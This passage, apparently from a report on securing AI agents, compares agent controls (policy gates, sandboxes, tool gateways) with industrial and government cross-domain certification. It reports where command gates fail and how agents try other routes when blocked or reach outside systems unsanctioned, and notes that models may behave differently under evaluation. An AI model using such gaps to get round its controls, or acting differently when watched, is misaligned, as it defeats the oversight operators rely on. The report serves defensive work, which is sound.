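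Messages between agents can carry an injection to parts of the system its author could not reach. Jing and colleagues explain in their survey that other agents may forward a message, summarise it or store it in shared memory, so one compromised agent can affect many. How far the damage spreads depends on which agents can contact each other and what they share. The zone map has no conduit from planning to payment. But if the purchasing agent and an accounts agent can both use the company's chat system, the two zones are connected, much as the private mobile network connected the wind farm to the heat plant.

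### Enforcement outside the model

Telling a model in its instructions to use only the permitted conduits may not stop it from using others. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the independent researcher Qishuai Jing (not the Jing of the survey) tested a similar instruction. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them rule on 150 proposed actions, five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous actions, and repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

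A model also can't meet Anderson's requirements. Outside text can steer it, it can't make other software consult it, and nobody can verify billions of parameters. The check therefore has to be in ordinary software that the agent can't change, and there are three usual places for it:

- A tool gateway is the program that carries out the agent's tool calls. It knows which field is an order number and which is a price, so it can apply rules about meaning. It sees nothing that the agent does by other means.
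- An operating-system sandbox limits the files and programs that the agent's processes can use. It applies to any script the agent writes, but has no notion of an order or a supplier.
- A network policy limits the addresses that the agent's machine can contact. It can't distinguish an honest message from a leak if both go to a permitted address.

The purchasing agent needs all three once it has a command line. Blocking edits to bank records at the gateway gives little protection if a script can connect directly to the supplier database.

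Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC similarly tells organisations to always run agents in a sandbox, deny network access by default where possible, and not rely on prompts alone. A proxy, an intermediate program that handles the agent's outside connections, can hold unusual requests until a person approves them. It can also add passwords and keys to requests, so the agent never has those credentials.

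The advice describes four levels of network restriction. The strictest allows no outside connection and requires the model to run on the organisation's own machines, so a manufacturer that rents its model can't meet it.

A flaw or a wrong setting can also open a way out of a sandbox, and a modern operating system is far larger than the one Anderson judged impossible to test completely. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit such weaknesses themselves. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of each layer's settings.

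### What a gate that judges commands can miss

Agents with a command line often work behind a policy gate, which examines each proposed command and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. Qishuai Jing built one from 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, small enough for a person to read in full. The test had 313 cases, a mixture of legitimate tasks, attacks and deliberate faults:

| Measure | Result |
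|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded with no controls | 98.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the gate and related checks, but no sandbox | 30.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the sandbox as well | 7.7% |
| Legitimate tasks that the full system refused | 11.1% |

The command rules left a large share of the attacks for the sandbox to stop. The figures come from one researcher's test of his own system, and for most cases he modeled the sandbox's behavior. When he ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded, but individual results often differed from the model's predictions.

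Testing revealed four faults in the implementation that design review had missed. In one early version, the gate checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run, so an agent could change the file after approval. Another version let an agent reuse an old approval. Jing's final version ties each approval to the exact contents of the file and cancels it after one use. The manufacturer's clerk needs the same protection. An approval for 40 bearings at £12.80 should cover that order once, and a change to the quantity should void it.

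The log also lost records when several programs wrote to it at the same time. With two programs, 9.7% of the records disappeared without an error, and with eight, 31.3% did. Staff using such a log to reconstruct a fraud could miss a crucial step.

Qishuai Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, moved the gate to Linux and ran 65 test programs with and without it. Without the gate, 25 of them had effects outside the permitted area. With it, none did, and the gate blocked no harmless program. The test cases detected 46 of 50 deliberate changes that Jing made to the gate's logic, and three of the four misses were due to gaps in the cases. A gate can therefore pass all its tests and still contain a fault.

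Some limits come from the gate judging commands one at a time, without carrying information from one to the next. If one command copies a rival's quote into a file called "notes" and a later one sends "notes" to a supplier, the gate has no record that the file contains a secret. The survey by Jing and colleagues describes the same difficulty with tool calls, where a sequence of calls that each look harmless can do damage. Labels that follow the data address this, but only if the sandbox stops the agent from moving data without them.

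The gate also can't detect effects outside the file system. Changing a delivery date or sending an email doesn't alter the folders it protects, so the tool gateway has to check those actions. When the gate can't determine what a command would do, it refuses the command or asks a person. This caution causes delays and extra approvals for the manufacturer.

### Agents that look for a way through

Industrial plants and cross-domain guards mostly face attackers who have to find a way in from outside. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also counts malicious or deceived insiders among the threats to a cross-domain solution, and Anderson's panel was chiefly concerned with legitimate users who abuse their access. Even so, a plant's engineers don't expect a controller that nobody has attacked to search for other networks, because it runs a fixed program.

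An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so if the order system refuses a connection, the model may try another route because the task is unfinished. This can happen without any injection, even if every text the model has read is trustworthy. Qishuai Jing makes this point about defences that only inspect an agent's input, and his tests treat the agent itself as the adversary.

In 2026, developers reported that agents they had thought were isolated had exchanged messages and reached outside systems. Turner reports that the NCSC's interim advice came after several incidents of unsanctioned or unintended activity.

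The manufacturer therefore has to examine the boundary from the agent's side as well as the supplier's. Staff should list every address, folder and account that the agent's processes can actually reach, and compare the list with the conduits on the zone map. CERT Polska's advice on mobile networks also applies to agents, so two that run side by side shouldn't be able to contact each other unless their tasks require it. Staff should store the gate's rules and the logs where no agent can write to them.

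The company also needs a way to stop the agent immediately. The NCSC says ending the agent's process may not be enough, and staff may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. It suggests running experiments during office hours at first, when people can intervene. The purchasing agent would then place no overnight orders until the controls had worked for some time under supervision.

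## Testing and certifying the boundary

Qishuai Jing wrote his policy gate, designed its tests and ran them himself, and the tests missed four of the 50 faults he had planted. A company that buys a gate or a guard knows less about it than its developer does. Plant owners and governments therefore have outsiders test the product, and they check each installation separately because staff can set up a sound product badly. In industry, the plant's owner usually decides which tests to ask for. Officials must approve a guard before anyone may connect it to a classified network.

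### Certificates for industrial products

Three parts of IEC 62443 set requirements that a supplier can certify against:

- Part 4-1 covers the supplier's development process, including threat modelling, secure coding, security testing, and procedures for handling reported flaws and issuing updates.
- Part 4-2 covers single components, such as a controller, a network switch or a piece of software.
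- Part 3-3 covers a complete control system made from such components.

ISASecure is a certification scheme based on these parts, run by an institute that ISA set up. Accredited private companies examine the supplier's development process, check the product's security functions against the standard and test the product for known vulnerabilities. The development process matters because a product test doesn't show how the supplier will handle flaws found later.

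The certificate states the product's capability security level, or SL-C. The standard defines each level by adding requirements to the one below. For people who log in to a system, the steps in Part 3-3 are:

| SL-C | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identify and authenticate every person |
| 2 | Give each person a unique identity |
| 3 | Also demand a second factor, such as a code from a phone, on connections from untrusted networks |
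| 4 | Demand a second factor on all networks |

The standard rates what an installed site achieves separately, as SL-A. A controller may let its owner change the factory password, but that capability gives no protection until someone uses it. Attackers entered the Polish heat plant through a controller that still had its factory password.

The difference can also favour the owner. An old controller that accepts commands from any sender has almost no capability of its own, but a conduit in front of it that checks every command can raise the level the site achieves. The standard calls this a compensating countermeasure.

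Suppose the manufacturer sets a target of 3 for use control in the payment zone and buys supplier-record software with a capability of 3. If two accounts clerks share one login, the achieved level is lower, because nobody can tell which clerk changed a bank account. The product's certificate is still valid, but the manufacturer, as the asset owner, has to find the shared login and either fix it or accept the risk.

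A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, so a changed version needs at least partial re-evaluation. Many plants change slowly. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor et al., 2025) reports that controllers commonly stay in production for 15 to 25 years, well past the end of vendor support. Owners rarely patch them, partly because production can't stop and vendors have to revalidate the system. The achieved level can therefore fall for years even though the equipment hasn't changed since the assessors tested it.

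### Laboratory tests for cross-domain solutions

The US government gives the owners of its classified networks much less choice. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office of that name maintains the security requirements for the cross-domain solutions that the government uses or sells to foreign militaries, and oversees the testing programme. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a set of slides by a Defense Department official (Adam, 2024), describes how a military organisation gets a guard approved. The guard must be on the office's list of approved products, known as the baseline, before anyone may deploy it.

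The approval process has four phases:

1. **Definition.** The organisation confirms that it needs a cross-domain solution and decides whether to buy, modify or build one.
2. **Verification.** Engineers design the installation, including its configuration and data policy. A laboratory tests the product if it is new or has changed.
3. **Validation.** Officials assess the risk they expect, engineers install the system, testers examine it on site, and officials assess the risk again.
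4. **Post-accreditation.** Inspectors visit, staff install patches, and officials renew the approval every year.

Modified and newly built products go to a laboratory that the NSA's office has certified. The amount of testing depends on what has changed:

| Test | What the laboratory examines |
|---|---|
| Full assessment | Every feature, including those the customer won't use, with most attention to new or changed ones |
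| Delta assessment | Every change since the last test |
| Regression assessment | The fixes for problems that an earlier test found |

Adam also lists separate tests for rule sets and for single components of a filter pipeline, so a new rule probably doesn't always require retesting the whole guard. The requirements change too, because the NSA's office updates Raise the Bar every year to address new threats, technologies and vulnerabilities.

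Building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Buying one from the baseline is usually cheapest and fastest, even if the customer needs new rules or formats. Officials are also pushing organisations to replace guards at single sites with shared services, which cost less to secure and maintain over the long term.

### Approving each installation

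Loughry's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems* (2014), describes the work behind these phases. At the time, officials distinguished certification of a product from accreditation of each installation. They have since adopted the terms assessment and authorisation, partly because the old words sounded final and people thought they could move an accredited system elsewhere.

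Three groups test a product during certification. The developer repeats its functional tests, usually while the certification authority watches. A group independent of the developer then verifies the product, and the certifier's penetration testers try to break it. The testers report each deviation from the expected results as a finding, and the developer has to respond to it.

The laboratory uses a representative set of filtering rules because each site will have its own. Installers write each site's rules with the owners of the data on each side of the boundary, and testers check the installation again before it connects.

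An official representing a data owner then formally accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the controls. Loughry reports that this approval lasted at most three years, and only if nobody made a security-relevant change without permission. The approval covers one release of the software on specified hardware. Developers could sometimes justify a minor change with extensive documentation, but a new feature or operating system invalidated the certificate immediately.

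A single approval, called type accreditation, can occasionally cover several sites. The sites must have identical hardware and software, the same kind of network and physical security, and users with equivalent clearances. This works for small ships of one class, such as destroyers, but generally not for aircraft carriers or ground stations, because their local networks differ too much.

### Seventeen months on an aircraft carrier

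Loughry illustrates the burden of these rules with the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt*, which went into a shipyard for nine months in 2007. Its new equipment was to include an upgraded cross-domain solution for the system that displays the positions of forces around the ship.

The certified version of the guard ran on an operating system whose own certificate covered only certain computers, which the manufacturer no longer sold. The operating system would not run on newer processors. Officials considered buying used computers but decided against it because they couldn't establish where the machines had been. The developer therefore had to move the guard to another operating system, which required a new certification.

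The carrier sailed without the display fully working. Months later, the Navy flew an installer, a trainer and a test team out to the ship, which had waited almost 17 months, mostly for the certification tests. The delay came from suppliers' product cycles and from an approval that named an exact configuration. Nobody had found a flaw in the old guard.

Loughry considers this delay routine. He quotes a deputy defence secretary as saying that an IT programme took 81 months from first funding to operation. That figure covers the whole purchase, not just the security tests.

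### Repeated tests and defence in depth

In the thesis, Loughry asked whether all this testing is worth its cost and studied two attempts to certify the same product, years and versions apart. The first was an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of IT products. It failed, although the product had passed demanding examinations for nearly 20 years. The developer had no experience with the Common Criteria. The later attempt succeeded, even though the product had a new operating system, new hardware and significant new functions, and neither the developer nor the certifier was very familiar with the criteria used.

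His main finding is that site tests can be duplicated. A cross-domain solution joins networks whose owners don't trust each other, and each owner has its own approving official. Each official may order a new round of tests, typically run by the same contractors, who already know the system and use similar or identical procedures.

Loughry argues that officials confuse this repetition with defence in depth, which means placing different protections one behind another so that an attacker who defeats the first meets the second. Repeating the same tests adds no protection, and the second round is likely to miss what the first missed, just as two similar filters tend to miss the same things. He concludes that the duplication raises the cost without increasing assurance.

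He also found that officials with different clearances can't discuss the system freely, so they may disagree about how much risk remains. In his model, giving every approving official the highest clearance would prevent leaks that the present rules cause.

The evidence is narrow and somewhat old. Loughry studied one product, using records from Lockheed Martin, and the US Air Force partly funded the research. The NSA's current cross-domain office dates from 2019, and its testing programme, which is meant to be uniform, may have removed some of the duplication. According to Adam's slides, however, several officials may have to approve one deployment.

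Loughry describes reciprocity, a partial remedy that officials were already discussing in 2011. Under reciprocity, an agency accepts another agency's documented tests and runs only the extra tests its own risk assessment requires. It still makes its own decision about the risk.

### Principles Based Assurance in the UK

The UK assesses products by Principles Based Assurance, in which the developer argues that a product resists certain kinds of attack in a certain use. NCSC's *Making principles based assurance a reality* describes documents that set out the principles and the claims to support. It recommends a structure of claims, arguments and evidence (CAE).

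For the manufacturer's order tool, such a case might look like this:

- **Claim:** a model can't change an order by more than the rules allow.
- **Argument:** only the tool gateway holds the credential for the order system, and the gateway checks every change against the rules.
- **Evidence:** the credential settings, the results of attempts to change an order by other routes, and a test of each rule.

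Engineers can produce much of this evidence automatically whenever they change the program. The NCSC expects the approach to allow continuous assurance statements because developers can build it into their normal engineering processes. For software that changes often, this could work better than a long laboratory test followed by a fixed certificate.

Commercial laboratories do the testing. For example, the testing company NCC Group reported in *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (April 2026) that Acubed IT's cross-domain platform had met the NCSC's expectations by this route. This is marketing material about a client, so it is evidence that companies use the method, but not that the method finds more faults than its predecessors.

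### What testers could certify in an agent

Governments have already let machines decide which messages may pass between networks. Loughry writes that until the early 1990s, an operator read messages on one network and retyped them on another. The first automated guard, Radiant Mercury, came out of the Gulf War, and its testers were exceptionally careful because no machine had been allowed to make the release decision before. But Radiant Mercury followed rules that people could read, and its testers knew what it should do with each message.

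In an AI agent, the same is true only of the ordinary software around the model. Four parts of the older procedures could apply to that software.

#### The gateway without the model

The purchasing agent's controls are designed to work even if an attacker has taken control of the model. Testers can therefore leave the model out and send tool calls directly to the gateway, including every call an attacker might want to make. If the gateway blocks the testers' edit to a bank record, it will block the same edit from any model.

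Fixed formats make the test more thorough. For an order of 40 bearings, the rules on status, date and quantity let the quarantined model pass on 4,640 combinations. A program can try all of them on a copy of the order system within minutes, and the purchasing manager can look at the worst result.

Under this arrangement, the gateway test also remains valid when the model changes. The company still has to test whether the agent does its job well, but it can do that without re-examining what the agent is able to do.

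#### A named configuration and use

An approval for the purchasing agent could list the version of the gateway program, its rules, the tools and their versions, the sandbox settings and the zone map. It would also state the approved use, such as handling supplier emails about deliveries. If a buyer then links a calendar to the agent, the approval no longer applies, because the testers never considered that source.

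The American division of labour would help here. A laboratory could test the gateway software once with representative rules, and each company would then test its own rules on site. A firm with 50 identical branches might get the equivalent of a type accreditation, as long as no branch added its own connectors.

#### Independent attackers

The testers should know the design and have time to adapt their attacks to it, since fixed attack texts make weak defences look strong. They should also work for someone other than the developer. They should look for routes around the gateway as well as attack its rules.

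Loughry's finding suggests that if the manufacturer has already paid for one test of the gateway, a second team should try something different, such as attacking the sandbox or the accounts staff who approve changes.

#### A person who accepts the risk

In the government system, an official signs to accept the residual risk of a particular installation. The manufacturer could have the purchasing manager sign for the order zone and the finance director for the payment zone. Each would accept a specific risk, such as "a captured model can delay any open order by up to two weeks". A manager can judge that more easily than a claim that the model resists 98% of attacks.

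The government's officials represent the owners of the data, but some of the manufacturer's data belongs to other people. A supplier whose confidential quotes the agent reads has no say in the approval unless its contract gives it one.

### What testers can't certify in a model

#### Models and tools that keep changing

If officials treated each new model as they treat a new operating system, every release would restart certification. A year-long approval process would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months. Companies that rent a model may also have little control over when it changes.

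A delta assessment retests only what a change affects. This works for ordinary software because engineers can find the affected functions. It wouldn't work for a model that has been trained further, because the training can alter the model's response to any text. Testers therefore can't safely skip any part of the assessment.

A single approval at the start is also risky because an attacker can later take over an approved component and use its access. The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent whose organisation gave a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up and never checked it again. An attacker took over the component, used the old permissions to reach account-management functions, and moved on to the agents that handled billing and refunds. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation, a list of permitted tools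 and versions, and a way to return to a version known to work.

#### Rates instead of proof

A tester can measure how often an attack succeeds against a model but can't prove that none will. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a given figure, a tester needs about this many attempts without a single success:

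| Rate to rule out | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

These numbers apply only to attacks like those in the test, not to new kinds that attackers develop later.

The six agencies also warn that an agent may act differently when it receives the same prompt twice, which makes a finding hard to reproduce. Models may also behave differently during an evaluation, so good results in a laboratory may not carry over to the company's mailbox.

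#### No complete description of the input

Adam first asks anyone who wants to move data between domains whether they have specifications for their protocols and data formats. With a specification, tests can cover every case. For example, each position in an eight-digit order number could hold any of 256 byte values. If the checker examines each position separately, 8 × 256 = 2,048 tests cover every byte value in every position, and a few more cover wrong lengths.

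An email has no such specification. Testers also need to know the correct result before they can report a deviation. They know the gateway must refuse a nine-digit order number, but they can't tell what a model should do with a clause like the false minimum order.

A certificate for the gateway therefore covers the worst the agent can do, but not whether the agent makes good decisions within the limits the gateway enforces. A buyer who takes "certified" to mean "the agent can't be fooled" may give the agent more freedom than the testers examined.

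### What AI security documents require today

No equivalent of the NSA's list exists for agents, but standards bodies and security agencies have begun to publish requirements. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement that a product must meet to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation.

#### ETSI

The most formal text is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, EN 304 223, from the standards organisation ETSI. ETSI first published the requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. That version had 13 core principles and 72 smaller ones that an organisation could track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

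These provisions bear most directly on separation and testing:

| Subject | Verb | What ETSI asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other systems | shall | Permissions only as the AI system's function requires, after a risk assessment |
| Development environments | shall | Separation and least privilege, with technical controls behind them |
| New settings or configurations | shall | Threat modelling and risk management for any risks that arise |
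| Testing before release and before deployment | shall | A security assessment by the developer, then tests by the operator |
| Released models that an organisation intends to use | shall | A repeat of the evaluations |
| Testers | should | Independent people with relevant skills |
| Major updates | should | A new round of security testing |

ETSI uses the word "separation" only for the environments where developers build and tune models. None of its provisions requires an operator to separate the part of an agent that reads outside text from the part that acts. The introduction names indirect prompt injection as a distinctive risk of AI, but the examples in the provision on threat modelling are data poisoning and two privacy attacks.

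The single-model purchasing agent from the invoice fraud could therefore come close to conforming. If the company has decided that the agent should update bank records, its permission to edit them is one that "its function requires". An assessor would have to object on other grounds, such as the quality of the risk assessment.

One stricter provision requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No language model that reads outside text could meet a literal reading of this requirement, and ETSI states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. An assessor will therefore have to decide how much resistance is enough. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers conformity assessment.

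Developers who find a threat they can't resolve must also tell the system's operators, who must tell the users. This requirement resembles a lesson from Loughry's work, where officials each knew only part of the risk. If the model's developer finds that hidden instructions succeed 3% of the time, the manufacturer needs that figure before its managers approve anything.

#### NIST

In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI systems, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's existing control catalogue, for one kind of system. American agencies already use an overlay for cross-domain solutions. According to Adam's slides, its current version dates from February 2023.

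This route could produce firmer rules on separation than ETSI's. SP 800-53 states its controls as commands, and AC-4, the control on information flow, begins with "Enforce". An agent overlay that included the AC-4 enhancements on filter pipelines and on content that fails a filter would give testers specific requirements to check. Whether operators had to comply would depend on who adopted the overlay.

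#### The security agencies

The guidance that six agencies published in May 2026 comes closest to a zone map. It tells developers to "separate agents for different functions" and to apply strict boundaries to the handoffs between them. It suggests roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", which roughly match the division between a quarantined model and one with tools. High-risk agents belong in separate domains, and no agent should be able to write to the logs.

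These are recommended practices written as instructions, and they include no test of whether an organisation has followed them. A Reader that passes free text to an Actuator would satisfy the division of roles but could still pass on an injection. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This adds less protection if the agents run on similar models, which tend to miss the same cases.

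Under the guidance, organisations should define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and arrange regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges.

The UK's NCSC, one of the six, published its own summary of the guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It added interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace that advice, according to the magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

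The interim advice covers much of what an approving official would want to see. Turner reports that it tells organisations to document which activities are in and out of scope, set "red lines" that the agent must not cross, and name the people responsible for higher-risk uses. Each agent should have its own identity. The advice also sets out levels of isolation for an agent's computing, from none, where it runs alongside other work, to dedicated hardware.

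The NCSC's guidance is advisory. It tells organisations, "You should combine prompts with technical and operational controls," and leaves them to decide which controls their risks require. The manufacturer could start an approval file with the scope document, the red lines and the isolation grade, but it would still have to find its own testers and decide what counts as a pass.
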